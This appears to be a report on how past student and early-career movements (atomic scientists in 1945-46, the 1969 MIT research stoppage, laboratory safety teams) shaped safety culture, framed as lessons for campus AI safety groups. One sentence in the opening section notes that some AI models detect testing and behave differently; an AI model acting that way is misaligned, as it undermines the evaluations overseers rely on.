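# What past student movements reveal about building a safety-minded research field

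## What a safety-minded field is and how student influence can be judged

A safety-minded field is one in which researchers routinely check for harm and reduce it, and are rewarded for doing so. Since 1945, students and early-career researchers (graduate students, postdocs and junior staff scientists) have tried to make nuclear physics, molecular biology, engineering and computing more safety-minded. They have lobbied legislators, stopped work for a day, signed pledges, founded campus chapters and written safety rules into competitions. Student groups at many universities are now attempting something similar in artificial intelligence.

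Safety rules in laboratory science are one example of what makes a field safety-minded. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has safety guidelines for work on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources. According to training slides from the University of Oregon, following the guidelines is a condition of NIH funding, they bind researchers at a funded institution even when their own projects get no NIH money, and a breach can cost the institution its grants. A committee at each institution reviews the experiments.

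Safety rules need people to run them, and some of those people are paid staff, such as the biological safety officer a university employs to oversee work with dangerous organisms. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy that would require any institution working at the two highest containment levels to give such an officer a vote on its biosafety committee.

A habit can influence behavior without a penalty to enforce it. At the University of Minnesota, the Joint Safety Team, run by graduate students and postdocs in two chemistry-related departments, has added "safety moments", short items about a hazard, to seminars and group meetings. The team works on norms, the shared expectations, written or unwritten, about how members of a field should behave, and makes no policy of its own.

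Nuclear engineers call this combination "safety culture". The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Safety Culture* defines it as the characteristics and attitudes that give safety issues the attention their significance warrants, as an overriding priority. The IAEA stresses in another document that safety culture is structural as well as attitudinal, which seems right for research fields too. Committee members who sign every form without reading it follow the rule without protecting anyone, and a good habit that depends on three enthusiastic students may disappear when they graduate.

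AI safety research is a young attempt to build all this for AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the technical part as work to make AI more trustworthy and not merely more powerful. This work includes assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, monitoring and controlling systems after release, and preparing society for the failures that get through. A typical problem is that some models can now detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, which undermines the test. Spending on making AI more capable still outpaces spending on safety, and organisers of university AI safety groups want more people to work on safety. Students are obvious candidates because many have not chosen a speciality and a campus gathers them in one place. The nonprofit Kairos supports the organisers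 of such groups through its *Pathfinder Fellowship* and also runs a programme that gives newcomers supervised research experience. Organisers call courses, fellowships and first jobs of this kind a talent pipeline.

### Three outcomes and what would count as evidence

A movement can leave behind researchers who go on doing safety work, policies that outlive the campaign, and a changed culture. Sociologists who study protest divide its effects in nearly the same way. In *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, Giugni (2008) reviews effects on policy, participants' lives and culture, and notes that scholars have studied policy most. In a later volume, Bosi, Giugni and Uba take up questions that had received little or no research, including how taking part affects the course of a person's life.

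To judge whether a student group produced lasting researchers, we need to trace its members by name and find out what they were doing ten years later, and whether it was safety work. Attendance figures don't show this. A list of distinguished alumni doesn't either, because whoever compiled it had no reason to include members who moved into other work.

Lasting policies are easier to trace. A historian can check whether a rule is still in force, whether anyone enforces it, and whether letters, minutes or testimony connect it to the group. The NIH guidelines are nearly 50 years old and still bind laboratories, although NIH proposed in August 2026 to replace them with a policy covering all biohazards. A pledge, meaning a public promise by individuals to refuse certain work or weigh its consequences, becomes a policy only if an institution adopts it.

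Culture is the hardest of the three to judge, since almost any movement can claim to have "raised awareness". Good evidence would come from repeatedly measuring attitudes or conduct, using the same questions with the same kind of people. The Minnesota safety team comes unusually close to this, though its data show that measuring culture is still difficult. Once a semester, volunteers from three or four laboratories walk through one another's rooms and score items such as protective equipment and chemical labels. Regular surveys also ask whether people would speak up if they saw an unsafe practice. *Semi-Quantitative Indicators of Safety Culture Evolution Through Graduate Researcher Led Initiatives* (Adrahtas, Bresnahan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a decade of this material, with about 51 research groups taking part in each of 19 semesters.

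Items marked "needs attention" became rarer every semester for the first two years. The average score is much harder to interpret because the team changed how it scored laboratories. The average fell 9.6% when the team added an "exemplary" grade above "acceptable", 8.7% when it introduced a points system with detailed criteria, and 8.6% when it began to require a comment or photograph to support high marks. These drops do not necessarily mean that the laboratories became more dangerous. During the pandemic the laboratories scored themselves, and when outside visitors returned in autumn 2021 the share of poor marks doubled. Researchers also come and go, so most of the people in the last survey were not in the first.

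Adrahtas and colleagues conclude that the team's work generally improved safety. The early fall in poor marks makes that plausible, but they were members of the team and had no department without such a team for comparison. Dow Chemical also helped to set the team up in 2012 and supplied the industrial practices that it copied, so it is unclear how much of any improvement was due to the graduate students.

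### The counterfactual effect

That is a question about the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. This effect can differ greatly from the obvious number, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 40 of a department's 1,000 students join a campus safety group. Five years later, 12 of them work in safety research, compared with 19 of the 960 who never joined.

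- The group advertises 12 safety researchers.
- A more careful organiser notices that about 2% of non-members made the same choice. Forty ordinary students would have produced roughly one safety researcher, so the organiser claims 11.
- But the 40 were not ordinary students. Say that 8 of the 12 had settled on safety work before the first meeting and would have reached it through a supervisor or their own reading. The group's effect on its members' careers is then 12 − 8 = 4.
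- If one of those four took a fellowship place that would otherwise have gone to somebody equally good, the field as a whole gained three.

The gap between 11 and 4 comes from selection, because groups attract people who already care. Selection is the main source of error in judging any student movement, and a larger membership does not remove it. Nobody observes the 8, so a researcher has to estimate it from people who resemble the members but missed the group, such as applicants who narrowly failed to get a place or students at a similar university with no such group. Historical movements almost never come with such a comparison.

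Asking participants is easier but gives much weaker evidence. One organiser quoted by Kairos believes the campus group "wouldn't even exist" without the fellowship, and estimates that if it did, it would have had about five times less impact. The organiser's gratitude is no doubt sincere, but the figure is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and it appears on the programme's own page.

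It is also hard to tell how much a student campaign contributed to a policy change. Officials may have been about to make the change anyway, or the campaign may have benefited from wider protests. The sociologist Scott Frickel points out in an interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), that national protests cluster in time, and that early movements build networks and openings which later ones use. A student group active in 1969 came after the civil rights movement and was one of many groups protesting at the time, so some of what it achieved may be due to those conditions.

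The other trap is that failed groups leave few records. A chapter that folds after two terms has no archive and no anniversary history. If 30 chapters start and only the 3 that survive keep papers, a historian working from those papers will overestimate how well chapters do. *The History of AI Rights Research*, a 2022 study of how a neighbouring field grew, concedes that causation is hard to assess from historical evidence and recommends interviews as a supplement. Interviews help reveal motives and influences that never reached print, but they help less with failed groups, whose members are harder to find.

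### What a theory of intellectual movements predicts for juniors

Because comparison groups are so scarce, a theory of when such movements succeed is useful for deciding in advance what to look for. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) treat attempts to redirect a field as similar to social movements. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from others in the field. Frickel told Muehlhauser that he thinks the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. In his view, ideas succeed when their advocates organise support for them.

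The theory consists of four propositions, all of them about likelihood.

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status members of a field are discontented with its main direction.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to resources such as funding, jobs and prestige.
3. It does better the more places it has where members can meet potential recruits over a sustained period, such as laboratories, departments and conferences.
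4. Its success depends on framing its ideas in ways that fit the concerns of people already in the field.

Juniors start at a disadvantage on the first two. Breaking with the mainstream puts a reputation at risk, and a professor with a permanent post can take that risk more easily than a doctoral student who needs a reference. In an anonymous reader's summary of the article, *R5* (2023), older, high-status scholars are best placed to lead, and well-connected younger ones are almost as well placed but more exposed to pressure. Lower-status members still matter a great deal, because they do the ordinary research that earns a movement respect, organise its conferences and edit its publications. According to the same summary, movements internal to a field are more likely to have young leaders than movements tied to outside politics, where the career risk is greater. That would make a student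 campaign against weapons research one of the harder kinds to sustain. This rests on one reader's summary, though, so it deserves less weight than the four propositions.

Juniors have the advantage in places to recruit because they already share offices, classes and laboratory benches with the people they want to reach. Framing could help or hurt them. An engineer may listen to a student who warns that a system cannot be tested adequately, but stop listening if the same student accuses the engineer of complicity.

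The theory predicts that juniors acting alone will rarely change a field for long, and that juniors who do have a lasting effect will have found senior allies, outside money and a steady place to recruit. A group of students that changed a field's rules despite united opposition from its senior members would be strong evidence against the theory, as would a well-funded group with eminent backers that had no lasting effect.

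There are two reasons to hold the theory loosely. The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), objects that it lists conditions that help or hinder a movement but explains little about how particular institutions and networks produce that result, though he credits Frickel and Gross with paying attention to failed movements, which many histories neglect. The theory also fits student activism imperfectly, because the movements it describes want a field to take up a programme of ideas, whereas some student movements wanted a field to stop doing something, or wanted Congress to act.

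### How the cases were chosen

This report draws on eight historical cases. In each, a technical field's work could harm people outside it, students or early-career researchers played a documented part, and enough time has passed to look for lasting effects on researchers, policies and culture. The cases also cover different methods, including lobbying, a research stoppage, pledges, campus chapters, graduation oaths and a competition, so that student activism is not judged by a single tactic. One of the organisations, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, closed in 2013.

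Groups were included only if there was enough written material to study, which tilts the set towards those that achieved something or at least lasted. The set therefore can't be used to estimate a success rate for student movements. Frickel made a similar point to Muehlhauser about his own discipline, that case studies give rich detail about single instances but do not by themselves produce general knowledge. Most of the eight groups are also American.

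Some of these were also not student movements in the strict sense. The Manhattan Project scientists who went to Washington in 1945 were mostly young staff, and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility drew members from the industry. Professors and junior researchers together organised the 1985–86 pledge to refuse missile-defence money. In the recombinant DNA affair, a graduate student's planned experiment raised the first concerns, but senior biologists led the response. At iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, students build the projects while the organisers set the safety rules. In mixed cases like these, any claim about how much credit young people deserve has to be based on who did what, and when.

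## Young Manhattan Project scientists and civilian control of atomic energy, 1945–46

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs. In the autumn of 1945 some of its younger scientists went to Washington to argue that civilians should control atomic energy. They helped block one bill and shape another, and they founded a lobbying organisation and a magazine that still exist. Most of them cared even more about putting the bomb under international control, which they did not achieve.

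### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

The argument began at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, whose scientists designed the reactors for making plutonium. By 1943 the main work on the bomb had moved to Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos. The political scientist John Mark Hansen points out in *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* (The Atlantic) that this gave those who stayed in Chicago time to think about policy.

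On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The next day Arthur Compton, the Met Lab's director, briefed his staff on its findings. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a flurry of activity after the briefing, and by 11 June a committee of seven had written a report. Its chairman, the physicist James Franck, was 63. Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, was also well established, while the chemist Glenn Seaborg was 33. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch did most of the drafting.

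Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because physicists elsewhere already knew the basic facts. They thought only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. An agreement required trust, and a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would struggle to convince others that it wanted the weapon abolished. They therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. They opposed a surprise attack even if an agreement looked unlikely, and thought that in that case even a demonstration might be a mistake, since it would start the race sooner and shorten the American lead.

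Very few people could read this. The surviving original, one of six copies, is marked secret under the Espionage Act, and officials inked out some of its sentences. The Interim Committee asked four scientific advisers, Compton, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, whether a demonstration could be as effective as bombing cities in making Japan surrender. They answered that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Von Hippel (2024) objects in *Not just Oppenheimer* that this question left out the Chicago scientists' main worry, the lesson the Soviet Union would draw from a surprise attack.

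Szilard then tried a petition, which gave junior staff a way to take part. In the first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked President Truman not to use the bomb at all in that phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it. He also sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In the cover letter, dated 4 July, he argued that the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence than Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis. He rewrote the text to win wider support. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them.

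Seventy people signed the final version, including Szilard. Eleven had "junior" in their job titles and nine were research assistants, though titles are only a rough guide to age. The director of the biology division and the physicist Eugene Wigner also signed. Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson were the only members of Franck's committee who did.

The petition never reached Truman. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. Groves held it until August, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and an assistant to Secretary of War Henry Stimson then filed it as secret. Two later lists in the same archive file divide the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, thinks officials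 probably used the lists to retaliate.

Secrecy explains much of the failure, because nobody could build public pressure over a weapon the public had never heard of. But reaching Truman might not have helped. The Interim Committee had reached its conclusion before Franck's group reported, and four of the project's most eminent scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, had since backed military use. Truman would have been weighing their opinion against that of junior chemists.

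### Three laboratories and a federation

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August made atomic energy a public subject. The War Department asked the scientists to keep "the greatest possible reserve", and for two months they mostly did. Meanwhile, they began to organise. Met Lab staff founded the Atomic Scientists of Chicago on 26 September, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Atomic Scientists of Chicago records, 1945-1955*, and others formed associations at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. They agreed on a slogan that few politicians wanted to hear: no secret, no defence, and international control.

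Of the 23 delegates at the movement's Washington office in November 1945, six were 35 or older and most were around 30. These are the best figures on their ages, and they come from *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding 2004), an undergraduate thesis that draws heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's standard 1965 history, *A Peril and a Hope*. The delegates were working scientists without senior posts, partly because the project had hired young people and partly because senior scientists stayed away. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton already advised the government, and none of them joined.

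The movement had senior allies, including the Nobel laureate Harold Urey, the physicist Edward Condon and Szilard. Frickel and Gross predict in their theory of intellectual movements that junior members will need such allies. The movement could also recruit in the existing laboratories, but only while the wartime staff remained.

Wartime limits on discussion shaped scientists' opinions at each site. At Chicago and Oak Ridge, security officers had kept researchers from discussing their work across departments, and the scientists came out of the war distrusting the army. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had insisted on open discussion within the lab, and scientists there were slower to oppose him when he asked them to trust the government's plans.

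By 31 October representatives of all the main laboratories had met in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. William Higinbotham, who had chaired the Los Alamos association, became the federation's chairman. The founders soon admitted scientists from outside the bomb project and renamed the group the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). SNAC's *Federation of American Scientists* describes the FAS as a federation of seven associations of scientists and engineers, organised in 1946.

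### The May-Johnson bill

The scientists came to Washington so quickly because of a bill that the War Department had drafted. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945, and Truman urged Congress to pass it. The bill would have put a part-time commission in charge of atomic energy and given daily control to a full-time administrator and deputy. Military officers could hold both posts, and scientists at the Met Lab expected that they would.

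Drueding does not think the bill was an open attempt to impose military control, because it allowed military officers but did not require them. The scientists had other reasons to dislike it. The commission could have suppressed any information it chose and would have had authority over nuclear fission research at any scale, and the bill made no allowance for a future international agreement. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, said that foreign scientists who read it would conclude that the Americans were preparing to bomb them.

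May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, and Groves was among those who testified in favour of the bill. At about the same time Szilard brought copies of it to Chicago, where the association met that evening to discuss it. Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram endorsing the bill. They hoped to calm the argument but made it worse, because many younger scientists had assumed that these men were representing them. Herbert Anderson, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, wrote to Higinbotham that his confidence in their leaders "is shaken".

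By 15 October several of the scientists were working from a Washington hotel. They protested that the hearings had lasted only one day, and May added another on 18 October, at which Szilard and Anderson testified. For the next six weeks scientists and their supporters visited and telephoned members of Congress, sent telegrams and wrote for newspapers. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Edward Levi, a law professor at Chicago, helped with the legal argument. The League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a trade union federation, joined the campaign for civilian control. Legislators and journalists were eager to meet the young scientists, in von Hippel's account, and few other people could explain the bomb to them.

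The Truman administration began to withdraw its support for the bill in early November. By December, so many senators opposed it that the Senate did not take it up.

### The McMahon bill and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Senator Brien McMahon chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy. Condon advised it, and scientists made up most of its early witnesses and gave its members lessons in nuclear physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced a substitute bill that met the associations' main objections. Congress amended it heavily over the next seven months.

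| | May-Johnson bill | McMahon bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy | Full-time civilian commission | Five full-time commissioners |
| Military role | Officers could hold the two top posts | No formal liaison body | Military Liaison Committee that could take disputes to the President through the service secretaries |
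| Information | Commission could suppress whatever it chose | Open unless the commission restricted it | Restricted unless the commission released it |
| Heaviest penalty for leaks | $300,000 and 30 years in prison | No more than under the Espionage Act | Death |
| International control | No provision | Later agreements would override the law | Commission to act consistently with international arrangements |

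Most of the tightening of the bill came after 16 February 1946, when news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Letters to Congress supporting the bill quickly dwindled. In March Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board that could review everything the commission was considering. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, won the sympathy of General Eisenhower, then army chief of staff, and agreed with Vandenberg to limit the board to military applications. The federation's leaders set aside their remaining objections to get the bill through, and the Senate passed it on 1 June.

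The House added 71 amendments to the bill and passed it by 265 votes to 79. When the two chambers appointed a joint committee to settle their differences, the scientists lobbied its members by telegram, telephone and personal visit. The committee kept military officers off the commission, as the scientists wanted, but it also retained the death penalty and wide powers for the FBI. Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946.

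The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material in the United States and nearly all the plants for making it. The Act also required the commission to support outside research, including research on protecting health, and to refuse or recall material from anyone who did not observe its safety standards. This last requirement is the part of the Act closest to a safety rule for laboratories. In Drueding's account, the scientists lobbied about secrecy, military influence and international control, which gives little reason to credit them with the requirement.

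Civilian control of the weapons themselves proved weaker than the scientists had hoped. Truman left almost the whole stockpile with the commission, but from Eisenhower's presidency onwards the military gained custody of nearly every weapon, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* from The President and the Bomb.

### International control

The scientists had made international control the first aim in the federation's constitution, but they knew less about how to pursue it than any of their other aims. Franck and colleagues had sketched two methods the year before. Inspectors could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for large-scale production, or they could permit production and account for every pound of uranium mined. In November 1945 movement scientists in Washington began detailed studies of inspection, and in January the work passed to a War Department committee that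 included several of them. A State Department group with Oppenheimer as its chief scientist drew up a control plan.

Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but by the spring of 1948 the negotiations were deadlocked. Lobbying had worked on Congress because its members answered to voters who admired the scientists, but it gave the scientists no influence over the Soviet government, whose consent every version of the plan required. In the Act, Congress put off sharing even industrial information with other countries until there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against its use for weapons.

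### Money, members and loyalty investigations

About 3,000 scientists took part in the wider movement, according to Briggle's *Federation of American Scientists*. The federation had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its own *Our History*. It was short of money in 1946, spending $23,368 between January and August and owing $10,000 by September. A separate Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, chaired by Albert Einstein, raised nearly $100,000 from its first appeal. It would have lost its tax exemption if it had paid for lobbying, so it supported public education and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* instead. The committee stopped raising money in 1948, when its members could no longer agree on a position.

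The Federation of American Scientists had about 30 chapters in the 1950s and two by 1970. Its 1969 budget was roughly $7,000, about a fifth of its annual rate of spending in 1946, even before adjusting for inflation. Jeremy Stone, who took over in 1970, recalls in the federation's *Revitalizing and Leading FAS* that it had 1,000 members and was "very near death".

Fear of disloyalty charges, which began before the Act passed, did some of this damage. In July 1946 Representative J. Parnell Thomas attacked the Oak Ridge scientists as subversive, citing their support for world government and their contacts abroad. Higinbotham worried that such attacks could destroy the federation and began checking colleagues for communist sympathies. That month the leaders of the federation's education committee dismissed their director, Daniel Melcher. They said they wanted someone better known, but the historian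 Jessica Wang, working from FBI files, has shown that they doubted his loyalty. Thirteen of his 14 staff resigned.

Thomas later chaired the House Un-American Activities Committee, which in 1948 called Condon one of the weakest links in atomic security. Condon got his clearance that summer, but he remained under suspicion. According to the American Association of Immunologists' *Immunology and Culture*, he eventually gave up a job in industry, and several universities withdrew offers to him. Scientists with fewer powerful friends were easier to punish. John Mauchly lost his clearance in 1950 because somebody claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy.

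The Federation of American Scientists' *The Early FAS and the FBI*, drawing on the same files, notes that the FBI's inquiry did not find that communists dominated the federation. Informants nevertheless reported on its meetings, and the commander of the Office of Naval Research's San Francisco branch sent a reluctant Navy scientist to join the local chapter and report back. Because many physics jobs required a clearance, a young physicist could lose a career over legal political activity.

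Historians weigh these pressures differently. Smith attributes the decline to the deadlock at the United Nations, which left scientists without hope of achieving their main goal, and to government advisory posts, which gave some of them another way to be heard. Drueding, following Wang, thinks this understates anti-communist pressure, including pressure that the federation's leaders put on their own members. The dates support both explanations. The debt and the Melcher affair came in the summer of 1946, well before the diplomatic deadlock, but the Emergency Committee stopped raising money only after the deadlock.

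### How much the lobbying mattered

A legal scholar writing in 1948 called the scientists "a major political factor" in the legislation. Stephanie Hinnershitz quotes this judgment in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, largely agrees with it, and adds that the scientists succeeded in their broader mission. Briggle, more cautious, counts the civilian commission as a major success for the campaign but finds the federation's own effect hard to assess. Smith noted that scientists with government posts tended to think their private advice had achieved more than the federation had. She replied that the federation's ability to rouse public opinion had often strengthened these scientists' position.

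The scientists' effect on the May-Johnson bill seems the best supported. Its sponsors wanted quick passage, the scientists obtained a second hearing, and the administration abandoned the bill within weeks. The main doubt is whether the bill would have passed quietly without them. Truman's adviser John Snyder also criticised it for neglecting peaceful research, and he may have done so without any lobbying. Even so, the bill's opponents needed delay, and the scientists were the people demanding it in October.

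The young scientists had less influence over the final Act. The main features of McMahon's first draft closely matched their wishes, but Congress moved away from them on secrecy and punishment as soon as the spy scare began. They also share the credit with older scientists. Szilard raised the alarm in Chicago, Condon advised the Senate committee and Hogness negotiated with Vandenberg. The younger scientists mainly supplied the people and time to staff an office and call on one legislator after another. In The Atlantic, Hansen credits the system that atomic scientists fostered with helping to prevent any further use of nuclear weapons in war. That claim covers decades of treaties and deterrence, and a ten-month campaign in Washington can account for very little of it.

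### Researchers, policies and culture

Some of the organisers stayed involved for decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *Federation Celebrates Its 50th Anniversary!* (1995) lists Higinbotham as chairman in 1946, 1951 and 1966, David Hill, who had signed Szilard's petition as an associate physicist, in 1954, and Donald Hughes of Franck's committee in 1956. But a list of chairmen includes only people who stayed. Von Hippel writes that most of the scientists went back to research and teaching. Nobody appears to have traced how many kept working on nuclear risks.

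The lasting policy was a civilian agency in charge of nuclear development, a substantial result for a group with one small office. The policy did little to slow the building of bombs, since the agency's duties included making them.

The cultural result is mixed. In December 1945, the Atomic Scientists of Chicago began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, with Rabinowitch as founding editor. The *Bulletin* gave researchers a permanent place to discuss the dangers of their work. It outlived the association and became the movement's most durable spin-off. Smith also traces the Pugwash Conferences, international meetings of scientists on reducing the danger of war, to the same impulse.

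But speaking out became riskier within the profession. By 1948 some members of the federation's education wing wanted to classify every public statement as scientific fact, disputed matter or personal opinion, and to issue only the facts in the organisation's name. According to the Federation of American Scientists' account of the FBI files, clearance rules also helped split the field into one political culture in the universities and another in the government laboratories. The physicists best placed to notice a danger in weapons work therefore often had the most to lose by mentioning it.

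## The 1969 MIT research stoppage and the Stanford student workshops

By the late 1960s, the Vietnam War had given young American scientists a new reason to question the purpose of their work. In the autumn of 1968, physics graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed that scientists stop research in protest. Two groups remained after the one-day stoppage on 4 March 1969. The student group soon faded, but the faculty group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, still exists. Later that year, students at Stanford University set up policy workshops for academic credit. One workshop proposed placing scientists in Congress, and professional societies began doing so in 1973.

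### From a research strike to two organisations

The idea came up over dinner at the home of Joel Feigenbaum, one of the physics students. Murray Eden, a professor of electrical engineering who helped plan the day, describes the dinner in his introduction to *March 4* (Allen, 1970), the published record of the talks. The guests wondered what would happen if scientists refused to do research until the war ended, then settled on stopping for a day. On 20 November Feigenbaum, Alan Chodos and Ira Rubenzahl took a draft statement to Kurt Gottfried, a visiting professor of physics. Chodos recalled in Inside Higher Ed (2019) that only Rubenzahl was an MIT student. Chodos and Feigenbaum had come from Cornell for the year because Gottfried, their adviser, was on sabbatical at MIT.

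Gottfried rewrote the draft and showed it to other physicists. Jonathan Kabat, a graduate student in biology, brought in his thesis adviser, Salvador Luria, who won a Nobel Prize the following year. Forty-eight faculty members eventually sponsored the statement, including the linguist Noam Chomsky and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Eden writes that the students wanted professors to take part partly on principle, because they hoped to involve everyone at MIT, and partly because professors would bring prestige and could persuade eminent people to speak.

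The students and faculty were uneasy allies. Many students thought the faculty were well-meaning but timid, and the faculty feared damaging MIT. In January the students drafted an open letter to Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser, who had said universities should help the Defense Department. Most of the faculty planners thought the letter raised side issues and refused to commit the other sponsors to it, so the students collected signatures themselves.

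Chodos had promised the magazine Science the story if it waited, but when he heard that a local paper was about to publish, he told the reporter to go ahead. The headline announced a "research strike". One prominent professor wrote to MIT's president about the danger of splitting the faculty and urged the physicist Hans Bethe not to speak. Three of the sponsors wrote to Science that they were not acting against MIT and only meant to pause their research for a public discussion, as The Washington Post reported in *Spreading Research Strikes Score on the Wrong Target* (1969).

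Eden gives another reason why the word "strike" grated. Many scientists thought of research as a way of life, and setting it aside for a day seemed to them a personal sacrifice, whereas a strike is something employees do to an employer. According to Chodos, the faculty leaders also had a tactical worry, because they knew that many colleagues would come to a day of discussion but not to an open protest.

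In late January the planners agreed to have two organisations, each in charge of its own sessions. The students had formed the Science Action Coordinating Committee (SACC) in December, with Chodos as chairman, and the faculty planners became the Union of Concerned Scientists. Cooperation was easier after that, although in February the Union's steering committee drifted into negotiations with critics of the stoppage without consulting the students. The critics suggested an official MIT convocation instead. Eden concedes that the faculty, who had often called the students irresponsible for threatening to act alone, were now doing much the same. The talks failed and the call for a stoppage stood.

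### Two founding statements

Both groups condemned the war and opposed chemical and biological weapons and the planned anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which was meant to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Both wanted science to turn towards social and environmental problems, and both asked colleagues to stop research on 4 March.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968) is mainly about the government and contains no demands of MIT. In it, the faculty proposed to keep examining policy in areas where science mattered, to find ways of moving applied research away from weapons, and to explore organising scientists and engineers for political action. They also asked students to think about these issues before helping to build destructive weapons.

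In the Science Action Coordinating Committee's *March Fourth Student Statement*, students also complained that university departments depended on Defense Department money and that MIT earned income from laboratories doing classified weapons research. They wrote that graduate students were finding fewer university research jobs and that many were being pushed towards military work. They objected to the draft and pointed out that 22 of MIT's 7,700 students were black. They asked scientists to withhold their research, even if it was valuable in itself, to protest the context in which they did it.

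The groups also disagreed about whether the political system could fix the problem. *Founding Document: Beyond March 4* (Gottfried, 1969), a second text for the Union, assumed that existing political and legal institutions could eventually control technology if scientists helped the public and Congress understand it. Gottfried wanted the Union to concentrate on "survival problems" such as the nuclear arms race, climatic change caused by pollution and, further off, genetic manipulation.

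SACC began with MIT. At its session on 4 March, Rubenzahl presented six proposals:

1. End the cooperative programmes in which students earned credit for classified military work in industrial laboratories.
2. Give no credit for classified theses or research, and offer no classified courses.
3. Set up a board to help students and staff find non-military jobs.
4. Abolish the campus programme that trained military officers.
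5. Phase out war-related research.
6. Ask the Defense Department to stop funding basic research.

An audience member asked what counted as war-related. Rubenzahl answered that SACC meant anything classified. That rule was easy to apply, but, as the questioner had pointed out, classification doesn't necessarily reveal what research is for.

### The day itself

Groups at 40 or more colleges and universities took part, according to the American Institute of Physics' report *Research Stoppage Focuses On National Science Goals* (AIP, 1969). In the *SACC Newsletter* (1969), the students counted about 50 schools besides MIT. Some of these held only lectures or letter-writing campaigns.

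At MIT, several thousand people heard at least part of the programme in an auditorium that seats about 1,200. Miller's *Demonstrations hit role of research* (1969), a student news service report, put participation at about half of MIT's 7,400 students, though nobody seems to have made an exact count. MIT's public relations office announced that research was continuing at close to its normal level. The organisers won national publicity and a large audience but did not stop much research.

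The best-known counter-demonstration was at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Jack Uretsky, a physicist there, and a new group called the Federation of Responsible Scientists organised a 16-hour "work-in". Miller reported that 80 of the laboratory's 1,200 scientists worked double shifts to make up for research lost elsewhere.

Eighteen MIT faculty members explained before the stoppage why they would not join it. In their *Public Statement* (Abkowitz, Bloomfield and colleagues, 1969), they supported the discussions and said they did not want a boycott, but they thought that stopping work prejudged the questions to be discussed. They also thought it implied that MIT's research was antisocial, when the great majority was either pure research or aimed at goals such as pollution control and medical technology. Because research took years or decades, they wrote, it could not be turned on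 and off like a faucet.

The first objection has some force, because the organisers did want to change policy and had already made up their minds about Vietnam and the ABM. The second seems weaker, because the students had said that a person's work need not be objectionable in itself. Jerome Wiesner, MIT's provost and a former science adviser to President Kennedy, had raised a more practical doubt in December. He asked what a single day with so little follow-up would achieve, and suggested that a continuing contribution to arms control would be worth far more.

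### Classified theses and the Instrumentation Laboratory

SACC tried to follow up on the stoppage. Over the next few weeks it held about half a dozen general meetings, which drew about sixty people on average, and listed similar groups at eleven other universities. Its members prepared final versions of the six proposals and voted unanimously for immediate withdrawal from Vietnam. They expected interest to fade, so they planned parades, rallies and guerrilla theatre to sustain it.

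Miller thought the ban on credit for classified theses was the most significant proposal from the MIT sessions. An MIT faculty committee came close to this position in 2002, when it recommended that no thesis research should require access to classified material. SACC's role in that is less clear. Harvard had already banned classified research on its campus before the stoppage, according to The Harvard Crimson's *March 4*, so MIT might have gone the same way without a student campaign.

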